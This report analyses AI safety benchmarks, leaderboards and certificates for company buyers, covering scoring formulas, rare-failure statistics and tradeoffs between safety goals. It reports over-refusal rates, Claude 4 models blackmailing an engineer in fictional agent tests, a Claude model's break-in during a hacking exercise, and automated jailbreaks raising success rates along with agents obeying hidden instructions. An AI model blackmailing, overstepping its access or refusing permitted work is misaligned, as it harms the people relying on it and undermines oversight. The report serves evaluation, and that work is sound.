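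Ranking by the minimum instead of the mean changes the order considerably. xAI's Grok 3 was 13th by mean, at 68.7%, but joint second by its worst domain score, at 40.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 was second by mean, at 86.0%, with a worst score of 31.8%. Those two minimums are nine and seven safe replies out of 22, so a difference of only two answers puts Grok 3 ahead. A minimum uses only a small part of the data and is more affected by chance than a mean is.

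Chance can also explain differences between the mean scores. When Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons, no two models differed significantly, not even the first and the last, which were almost 34 points apart. The test had little power because it treated each model as ten domain scores that vary widely. The result is still a good reason not to buy the second model over the fifth for a 0.7-point lead, though it doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

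The domain names can also mislead. For a misinformation policy, Aymara's software writes prompts such as a question about whether vaccines cause autism. A model can correct famous myths like that and still misstate a company's leave rules. The privacy and impersonation policy covers both revealing personal details and writing in a real person's name, and developers may see some of the latter as satire. A buyer worried about the salary file would therefore learn little from the 24.3%. None of the ten domains tests what an agent does with its tools.

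### What the failures cost

Buyers can set weights more deliberately by estimating what each failure would cost them. Suppose the company in the invented example also knows how many times each model fails per 100,000 tasks in ordinary use.

| Failure | Cost of one | A: failures | A: cost | B: failures | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | $5 | 400 | $2,000 | 1,600 | $8,000 |
| Offensive content | $50 | 20 | $1,000 | 140 | $7,000 |
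| Data leakage | $2,000 | 6 | $12,000 | 15 | $30,000 |
| Unsafe action | $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 | 1.1 | $110,000 |
| Total | | 430 | $415,000 | 1,756.1 | $155,000 |

B fails about four times as often as A, but its failures cost less than half as much in total, so ranking the two by cost reverses their ranking by mean score. Almost all of A's cost comes from four events.

In the example, each point lost on a test represents 100 factual errors, 10 pieces of offensive content, one leak or a tenth of an unsafe action per 100,000 tasks. With equal weights, one unsafe action therefore lowers the score by as much as 1,000 factual errors. At $5 an error, that values the unsafe action at $5,000, but the company puts its cost at $100,000. To match the company's costs, the weights on facts, content, data and actions would have to be in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4 : 20.

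The result depends on the assumed costs, especially the cost of a leak. With everything else fixed, B remains cheaper as long as an unsafe action costs more than about $10,300, so the company could have overestimated that cost ninefold without changing its decision. A factual error would have to cost over $220 before A became cheaper. But A would also be cheaper if one leak cost more than about $31,000, and a leaked customer file could easily cost that much.

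The ranking also depends on how the company uses the assistant. If the company never connects it to any tools, the last row of the table no longer applies, and A costs $15,000 against B's $45,000. That reverses the ranking, and no general-purpose safety score can give both rankings. A total in dollars still has the weaknesses of any expected loss, but unlike with a composite score (one number computed from several measurements), people can see the prices and argue about them.

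### Failures too rare for a test to catch

The company also had to know that A commits four unsafe actions per 100,000 tasks and B commits 1.1, which is much harder to find out than it looks from the table. In a trial of 1,000 ordinary tasks, A would have a 96% chance of committing no unsafe actions and B a 99% chance, so both would probably get a perfect result.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure. If the model fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So n tasks without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 tasks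 in total.

By this rule, a perfect result on AILuminate's roughly 1,000 prompts about indiscriminate weapons would put the rate of violations on prompts of that kind below about 0.3%, or 1 in 330. The estimated rate can also be very uncertain when a model has failed some tests. If A's rate came from one run of 100,000 tasks with four unsafe actions, the 95% interval would run from 1.1, which is B's rate, to 10.2 unsafe actions per 100,000 tasks. Published benchmarks seldom report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

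Testers write prompts that provoke failures so that they don't have to run enormous trials. Model A can therefore fail 40% of the test on actions but only 0.004% of tasks in use. Difficult prompts show differences between models, but they don't measure how often such situations arise at a particular company. To turn a test score into a failure rate, someone has to assume a conversion or collect records from real use.

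The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the tasks the system will be given. Prompts written from a few hundred templates are not independent, because a model that handles one version will usually handle its near-copies, so 300,000 such prompts provide much less evidence than 300,000 independent ones. After an update to the model or its instructions, the count of trials starts again from zero.

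Attackers break both assumptions because they choose their requests deliberately and can reuse wording that works as often as they like. The *AILuminate* paper describes a small study for MLCommons in which the company PRISM Eval used an automated method to improve jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so a fixed list of prompts is a poor measure of how well each system resists someone who adapts. MLCommons accepts that an expert attacker would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies than its main benchmark reports, and it has a separate jailbreak benchmark in draft.

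Resistance to attacks may be better measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A buyer can compare that sum with what an attacker stands to gain, but can't simply average it with a percentage of correct answers.

### What the tests measure

Combining safety tests into one score assumes that each test measures safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether many of these tests measure general ability instead. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination of results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's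 value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
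| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. A developer could therefore raise its "safety" results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA simply by training a larger model, which makes safetywashing possible. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to follow capability, while tests of how it behaves may not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

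A test that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful to a buyer. An assistant that knows more may make fewer factual errors, which benefits a company whether or not the developer calls it safety. But when such tests dominate an average, a more capable model that scores better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA and worse on sycophancy looks safer overall.

The 2024 results concern models that are now old, but later work supports much of the argument. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on the tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour. The conclusions held when models released before and after October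 2024 were analysed separately.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models differently. In one analysis, the format of a test, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another model, was a better predictor of agreement than its subject. They also examined a bias test called BBQ, which might describe a man and a woman and ask which of them is strong, though the passage gives no clue. A prejudiced model may guess the man, but so may one that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. Because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things, the researchers don't take the weak agreement as proof that safety tests are badly made. It is still a reason not to treat the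 result of one test as a measure of everything the word covers.

Tests of agents agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings matched on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical). They scored 0.10, which is no better than chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks and also found very different rankings. Disagreement among these three is to be expected, because one tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, another whether it obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and the third whether it can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents.

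The third of these, R-Judge, also shows how a scoring formula can go wrong. Its main score, F1, combines precision (how many of the "unsafe" verdicts are correct) with recall (how many of the unsafe records the model catches). About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, which gives 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability also depends on the formula, with a standard knowledge test correlating at 0.76 with F1 but 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared.

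Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored best of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks. But it resisted only 32% of the hidden instructions, close to the worst result, and correctly cleared only 4% of the harmless records. AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that attempts the task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. A company that chose its agent by that score alone could get one that follows instructions hidden in a stranger's invoice.

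## Conflicts between the goals inside the label

Models often rank differently on different safety tests, but that alone doesn't prove the goals conflict, because a developer may have worked on offensive content and neglected unsafe actions. Before-and-after measurements of one model are better evidence of the tradeoffs NIST warns about.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A language model could avoid every factual error by replying "I don't know" to everything, but a useful model has to answer some questions it might get wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models guess too often. One cause lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, then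 after this stage a model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach models to decline such questions, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

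Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions, and a guess on any of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. The first model guesses on those 30 and gets 76 right and 24 wrong overall. The second declines to answer them and gets 70 right and none wrong. The first model scores higher on accuracy, even though only it makes factual errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. With a required confidence of t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the guessing model's score falls to 52 while the other model's stays at 70.

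How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. If a wrong answer about employee leave costs a company $5 and an unanswered question costs $1 of someone's time, the guessing model costs $120 and the declining model costs $30. Guessing becomes cheaper once an unanswered question costs more than $4. A buyer therefore needs both the error rate and the share of questions left unanswered, because a single accuracy or hallucination figure leaves one of them out.

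Developers can adjust this balance in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the tradeoff between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severe losses elsewhere, particularly in larger models. Instructions can have a similar effect. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a system that told models to abstain when they lacked evidence gave false answers in at most 4% of cases, but GPT-4o and its smaller version also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 questions, so 10% is at most five, and both models are now old. The evidence that rewards and instructions shift this balance is much stronger than the evidence for how much they shift it in current products.

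### Strict filters and harmless requests

A content filter typically gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in wording, so lowering the threshold blocks more of both. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A lenient setting stops 80 of the harmful ones and blocks 0.2% of the rest, or about 2,000. A strict setting stops 95 and blocks 2% of the rest, or about 20,000. The strict setting therefore refuses about 1,200 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. That may be a good tradeoff for preventing help with a nerve agent but a terrible one for preventing a swear word, which is a reason not to use one threshold for everything called "unsafe content".

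*OPIUM* (2026) measured the conflict in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first method strengthened the model's refusals by adjusting the internal activity associated with refusing. The second, a refinement, was meant to do this without making the model refuse harmless requests.

| Version of the model | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.50% | 56.29% |
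| Stronger refusals | 14.06% | 38.36% |
| Refined method | 27.50% | 61.32% |

The stronger refusals more than halved harmful help, but the model also fully answered about a third fewer harmless requests. The refined version was better than the original on both measures, so the two goals do not always conflict, but it kept only 5 of the 18.4 points of safety gain.

Current models rarely refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous when the cases are easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older collection of such requests (for example, how to kill a Python process), but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder collection. These prompts are designed to provoke refusals, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

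People in some professions face the hard cases every day. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20.0% of legitimate biology research requests, or 38.0% if partial answers count as refusals. Three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, which suggests that its refusals depended more on the subject than on the risk.

A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the model. On a difficult test set called OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three-quarters of these refusals, and a provider can change it without retraining the model.

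Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the general version, has stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's published results, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused this loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the filters still block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution", but says they do so less often than Fable 5's filters did at launch. Better filters can therefore ease the conflict.

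These safeguards may create a second conflict. When they trigger, they can pass the work to a fallback model, and paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on that model. Safeguards against misuse by customers could therefore leave customers more exposed to attack by others. Confirming this would require repeating the same attacks with the safeguards switched off.

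Comparisons of different companies' models give less consistent results. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier finding that safety scores and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models, so models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models, whose over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and found almost no relationship between over-refusal and help with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.032).

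The second result is compatible with the conflict. Models differ both in how strict they are and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Greater strictness reduces harmful help but increases over-refusal, while better judgement reduces both, so the two effects can cancel out across a group of models. Several of the 21 models also gave almost no harmful help, which leaves little variation to correlate with over-refusal. A buyer therefore can't tell from a low rate of harmful help how many harmless requests a model will refuse.

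Most safety scores don't include a measure of usefulness. A useless chatbot that refused every request would still meet the limit for AILuminate's top grade, because it would give no violating replies to the benchmark's 12,000 prompts.

### Correcting bias at the expense of facts

The best-known conflict between reducing bias and getting facts right occurred in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and some of the images showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people within weeks of launching it. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused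 some harmless prompts.

The correction had a sensible purpose. If most photographs of doctors in the training data show white men, an image model will keep drawing white men when someone asks for "a doctor". Varying the people is reasonable there because the request has no single correct answer, but historical facts limit who can appear in a picture of a particular army in a particular year. A test of variety in generic portraits would have shown an improvement, and only a separate test of historical pictures would have revealed the errors.

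However, this is one product's failure, and Google did not publish an error rate for it. It shows only that a correction for bias can cause factual errors when developers apply it too broadly.

### Privacy and the records needed to catch misuse

To find out whether an agent deleted a database, a company needs a record of the commands the agent ran. To catch an employee using the assistant for fraud, it may also need the employee's messages. Those records will also contain salaries, illnesses and complaints about managers, and every stored copy could leak. The Muse conversations described earlier became searchable because other companies had logged the web addresses.

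The hardest part of this conflict is deciding how long to keep the logs. Suppose the delay between an incident and its investigation follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. If a company keeps its logs for T days, the share of incidents still on record when the investigation begins is 1 − e^(−T/60). Keeping logs for 30 days covers 39% of incidents. Keeping them for 90 days covers 78%, but triples the amount of sensitive data the company holds.

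Months can pass between an incident and its review. Anthropic's review in the summer of 2026 relied on stored transcripts, and one of the four break-ins dated from January. A rule to delete transcripts after 90 days would have removed that evidence. Because the transcripts came from tests, keeping them had little effect on customers' privacy, but keeping records of real conversations would affect it more.

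Written records may also become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A company could store every word such a model produced, with all the harm to privacy that involves, and still not know why it did something. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

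A company can reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring by keeping less of each conversation. A list of commands and file names would show that an AI office assistant had deleted a customer database without showing what anyone had asked it about their pay. Such a list would be less useful for detecting fraud, where the messages may be the evidence. No measurement yet shows how many more incidents a company catches for each increase in the personal data it exposes. A single "trustworthiness" score that rewards both privacy and monitoring would hide which one the provider had favored.

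### One training method, five results

Companies commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured its effect on five parts of "trustworthiness". They trained four small open models on about 100,000 examples from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared each model before and after.

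| Measure | Average relative change after training |
|---|---|
| Recognising immoral acts | 31% better |
| Toxic language | Almost none |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher |
| Accuracy on common misconceptions | 25% lower |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher |

A developer that reported only the ethics result would have made its model look safer, because the share of immoral acts it failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 39%. But agreement with stereotypes rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with whatever a user said, and the bias test asked them whether they agreed with biased statements. Helpfulness could also explain the privacy result, because in that test a user gave the model a piece of information, stressed that it was private and then asked for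 it back.

Bias and factual error rose together here, whereas an attempt to reduce one in Gemini increased the other. So whether two measures conflict depends on the method as well as the measures. These results also come from older models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and from a dataset that was not designed to improve privacy or reduce stereotypes.

Newer work finds less conflict among the harms that developers target together. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures at once, including misinformation, harassment, deception and help with harmful activities. The agents worked for a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Another AI system held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained version to score it.

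On the smaller model, 116 of 340 versions improved on all ten measures, and on the larger one 141 of 227 did. A single label loses little information in such cases, because if one version is better than another on every measure, any weighted average with positive weights ranks it first. But 135 of the 340 versions gave more help with harmful activities than the untrained model did, although most of these increases were small. The agents were also rewarded for improving everything together, so their success shows that the ten goals are compatible but doesn't show that a developer who works on only one can ignore the rest.

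The ten measures did not cover refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused significantly more of these requests than the original, which accounted for 69 of 73 rejections on the smaller model and 84 of 90 on the larger. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model closed 88.3% of the gap to a perfect result on harassment, against 32.5% for the best version that passed. It beat that version on nine of the ten measures and would have ranked first under a label built from all ten, but they rejected it for over-refusal. Its average over-refusal rating was only 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, however, and the rating came from the adversarial conversations, so it doesn't show how often the model would have refused ordinary users.

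In separate experiments, the agents tackled one failure at a time in smaller models. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if the results were independent, ten falls out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 1,000. The results were not fully independent because all the tests used the same 200 prompts. Even so, the pattern is a reason to check whether a safer model still follows instructions.

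The joint experiments did not score data leakage or unsafe actions by agents, so they don't show how these trade off against other safety goals, including some of the trade-offs that matter most to a company buying an office assistant. Measures can also improve together as general ability increases. When a more capable model makes fewer factual errors and also understands harmless requests better, a combined score correctly reflects the improvement. But scores on some behaviour tests correlate negatively with capability, so a buyer can't assume this holds for everything under the label.

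### Whether good behaviour carries over

A joint label would also lose less information if good behavior trained in one setting carried over to others. Anthropic's evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas where they acted as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools and did not carry over well enough to agents. A model's good safety score as a chatbot could therefore have been a poor guide to its behavior with access to a company's email.

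The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations that closely resembled the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, and it could make a model look safer while making the remaining problems harder to find.

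Training on less similar material worked better. In one dataset, the user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice without using tools. Training on this dataset matched the roughly 1% result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Another experiment used stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements persisted through further training.

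In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) exposed two models to different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models adopted different values. A description of the final training stage is therefore not enough to predict how a model will behave in situations that stage didn't cover.

Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the fictional dilemmas. But a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried out one of the four break-ins described earlier. Blackmail and recklessness in a hacking exercise are different faults, and the exercise was an unusual setting, but both would count as unsafe actions on a checklist. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change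 its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A company that wants to give an agent access to its database should therefore ask for tests of agents with that access, whatever the model scored in conversation.

| Pair | Relationship | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and unanswered questions | Conflict | Clear mechanism; small tests of older models |
| Harmful content and refusal of harmless requests | Conflict when a developer makes one model stricter; better judgement improves both | Before-and-after tests; mixed results across models |
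| Bias correction and historical accuracy | Can conflict | The Gemini case, without an error rate |
| Harassment, deception, misinformation and seven other harms | Can improve together | Joint training of two open models, with over-refusal as the main cost |
| Stereotypes, factual errors and privacy leakage | Worsened together under one form of training | Four small models, 2024 |
| Safe conversation and safe use of tools | Sometimes improve together | Anthropic's experiments; carry-over depends on the training |
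| Privacy and logging | Not yet measured | Conflict expected, because logs contain personal data |
| Limits on misuse and resistance to attacks on users | Not yet measured | Successful attacks on a fallback model, with no test of the safeguards' effect |
| Data leakage and unsafe actions when a company restricts an agent's access | Not yet measured | Joint improvement expected, at some cost in usefulness |

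## What company buyers see: model rankings and certificates

A company that buys an AI product usually knows less about it than the seller does. Developers of closed models don't share the parameters, and a buyer who had them still couldn't tell from them how often the model leaks data. The seller also has records of failed tests, customer complaints and incidents. A trial helps a buyer find common failures. If an assistant gets 2% of questions about employee leave wrong, a trial of 200 questions has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. But ruling out a rare failure can take hundreds of thousands of tasks, and few buyers can run that many. Buyers therefore depend on other people's evidence most for rare failures, which can also cost the most.

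The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose half the agents on sale are careful and half are careless. A careful agent is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs $75,000 to build, while a careless one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $70,000. Vendors of careful agents can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market.

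A certificate can keep careful vendors in business, but only if careless vendors find it harder to get. Suppose it costs a careful vendor $15,000 and a careless one $70,000, because the careless vendor has to rebuild its product first. The careful vendor sells its certified product for $100,000 and makes a profit of $10,000 after all its costs. The careless vendor would only break even with a certificate, so it does better selling without one for $40,000. If anyone can get the certificate by doing $15,000 of paperwork, careless vendors will get it too, and buyers again won't be able to tell which vendors are careful. A label that covers several kinds of failure can have requirements that are hard to meet for some kinds and easy for others.

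### Microsoft's safety ranking

Companies use Microsoft Foundry to choose and run AI models. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced a ranking of "the safest models" alongside those for quality, cost and speed. Liu recommended it especially for regulated or high-risk fields such as healthcare, education and financial services. A chart plots safety against quality, so a customer can pick the safest model at a given quality or the highest-quality model that meets a safety threshold.

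Microsoft reports results from three safety benchmarks, but as of April 2026 only HarmBench set the main ranking.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What the score measures | In the main ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Respond to requests for harmful material | How often it complies | Yes |
| ToxiGen | Judge whether sentences about 13 minority groups are toxic | Recognition of hate speech | No |
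| WMDP | Answer questions on biological, chemical and computer security | Knowledge that could help an attacker | No |

ToxiGen tests how well a model recognises hate speech, and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests its knowledge of dangerous subjects. Neither measures how the model behaves. A model that recognises hate speech well may still write it when a user asks, so a good ToxiGen score mainly suggests that the model would make a useful content filter. A model with a high WMDP score, which Microsoft treats as bad for safety, can know a great deal about pathogens and still refuse to help anyone misuse them. A drug company may want a model with that knowledge. Keeping both tests out of the main ranking was sensible, but a buyer who browses the separate tables has to remember that a high score is good on ToxiGen and bad on WMDP and HarmBench.

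HarmBench measures how models behave. Its prompts cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and "general harm". Microsoft sorts them into three groups (standard, contextual and copyright) and, according to Liu, combines the groups into one rate. Because that rate is an average, a model that helps more with cybercrime can still get the same score if it reproduces fewer copyrighted texts.

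Microsoft's name for the rate, "attack success rate", is misleading because the testers send HarmBench's requests directly, without techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The ranking therefore measures how a model responds when someone asks plainly for something harmful. A determined attacker would rephrase the request, and MLCommons' study of jailbreaks shows how much difference that can make.

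The testers also switch off Foundry's content filters, which a customer would normally leave on. This measures the model alone, but the ranking can change once the filters are on. Suppose model X complies with 5% of the harmful requests, nearly all of them for abusive content, and model Y complies with 3%, nearly all of them about cybercrime, so Y ranks as safer. Microsoft's default filters look for violence, self-harm, sexual content, hate and unfairness, but not for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If they catch 90% of X's failures and none of Y's, X's rate falls to about 0.5% while Y's stays at 3%.

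The ranking leaves out several failures from the office assistant example. None of the safety benchmarks tests data leakage or unsafe actions. Microsoft does test how well models select tools, but counts the result towards quality. Only the misinformation prompts cover factual error, and they test whether a model will write falsehoods on request, not whether it makes mistakes of its own. A separate table for "groundedness" uses TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, where scores largely follow general capability. Refusing harmless requests doesn't lower a model's safety score. A model that refused everything would score poorly on quality, but one that refused only harmless questions that sound dangerous probably wouldn't.

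How much these gaps matter depends on who will use the product. Suppose a company's employees give an assistant 100,000 tasks a year, and ten of those ask for something offensive. A model that complies with 2% of such requests will produce 0.3 fewer offensive replies a year than one that complies with 5%. At $50 per reply, as in the earlier cost example, that saves $15. If the higher-ranked model also leaks data 15 times a year and the other leaks it six times, the extra leaks cost $18,000 at $2,000 each. The ranking would be far more useful for a public chatbot that thousands of people try to provoke every day. It would also matter more if one of the ten requests could lead to severe harm.

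Microsoft acknowledges much of this. Liu wrote that no single open benchmark can represent the full range of model safety, and that the results may overestimate or underestimate real-world performance. Microsoft also advises customers to test models on their own data. But these warnings are in the explanatory text, so a customer who sorts a list by safety can easily miss them.

A ranking can avoid the problem by covering one kind of risk and naming it. FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of an attack and covers only chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports costs from $58 for the weakest of the four models ranked in July 2026 to more than $14,000 for the two strongest. Buyers are unlikely to mistake these figures for a measure of how accurately an assistant answers questions about the leave policy.

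### A certificate for AI agents

Foundry ranks models, but most companies buy finished products, in which someone else has already connected a model to tools and data. AIUC-1 is a certificate for such products. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Co-founder Rune Kvist compared it to SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Many business customers expect software suppliers to have one. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align companies' incentives, because voluntary safety commitments were already weakening. He predicted a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast.

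The vendor first identifies the agent it wants to certify. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC then checks that the required controls exist. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The vendor renews the certificate every year, and the tests recur every three months.

The 15 July 2026 release of the standard has 51 active requirements. AIUC reproduces that release in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, a body that coordinates financial regulators.

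| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another; prevent leaks of passwords |
| Security | 10 | Detect malicious instructions; keep agents within their authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive, biased or deceptive output; keep to the intended subject |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations; restrict unsafe use of tools |
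| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; keep logs; tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks; prevent misuse for mass-casualty weapons |

"Safety" is only one of the six domains, and it mostly concerns what an agent writes. If an agent deletes the customer database, that counts as a failure of reliability and security. A buyer who asked a vendor only for its safety results would therefore miss this failure, even though an engineer would call it unsafe.

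The two requirements on society make up 4% of the total, but that share is a poor measure of their priority. Under AIUC-1, a vendor must meet every mandatory requirement that applies to its agent, so it can't offset weak protection against weapons misuse with better failure plans, as it could with a composite score. What a buyer learns depends on the evidence used to satisfy each requirement, which varies greatly.

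| Failure | What AIUC-1 requires | Outside test every three months? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Safeguards, and a plan for errors that cost customers money | Yes |
| Offensive content | Safeguards, and a plan for harmful output | Yes |
| Data leakage | Limits on access, separation of customers' data, protection of personal and secret information | No separate test, but tests of tool use include attempts to reach restricted information |
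| Unsafe action | Limits on tools and authority, with monitoring | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons | Guardrails, or documents describing them | No |

AIUC-1 covers the office assistant's likely failures far better than Foundry's ranking does. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the standard's consortium, highlights the tests of tool use because an unsafe tool call is a real action that may be irreversible. The author knew of no other compliance framework that explicitly addressed this risk.

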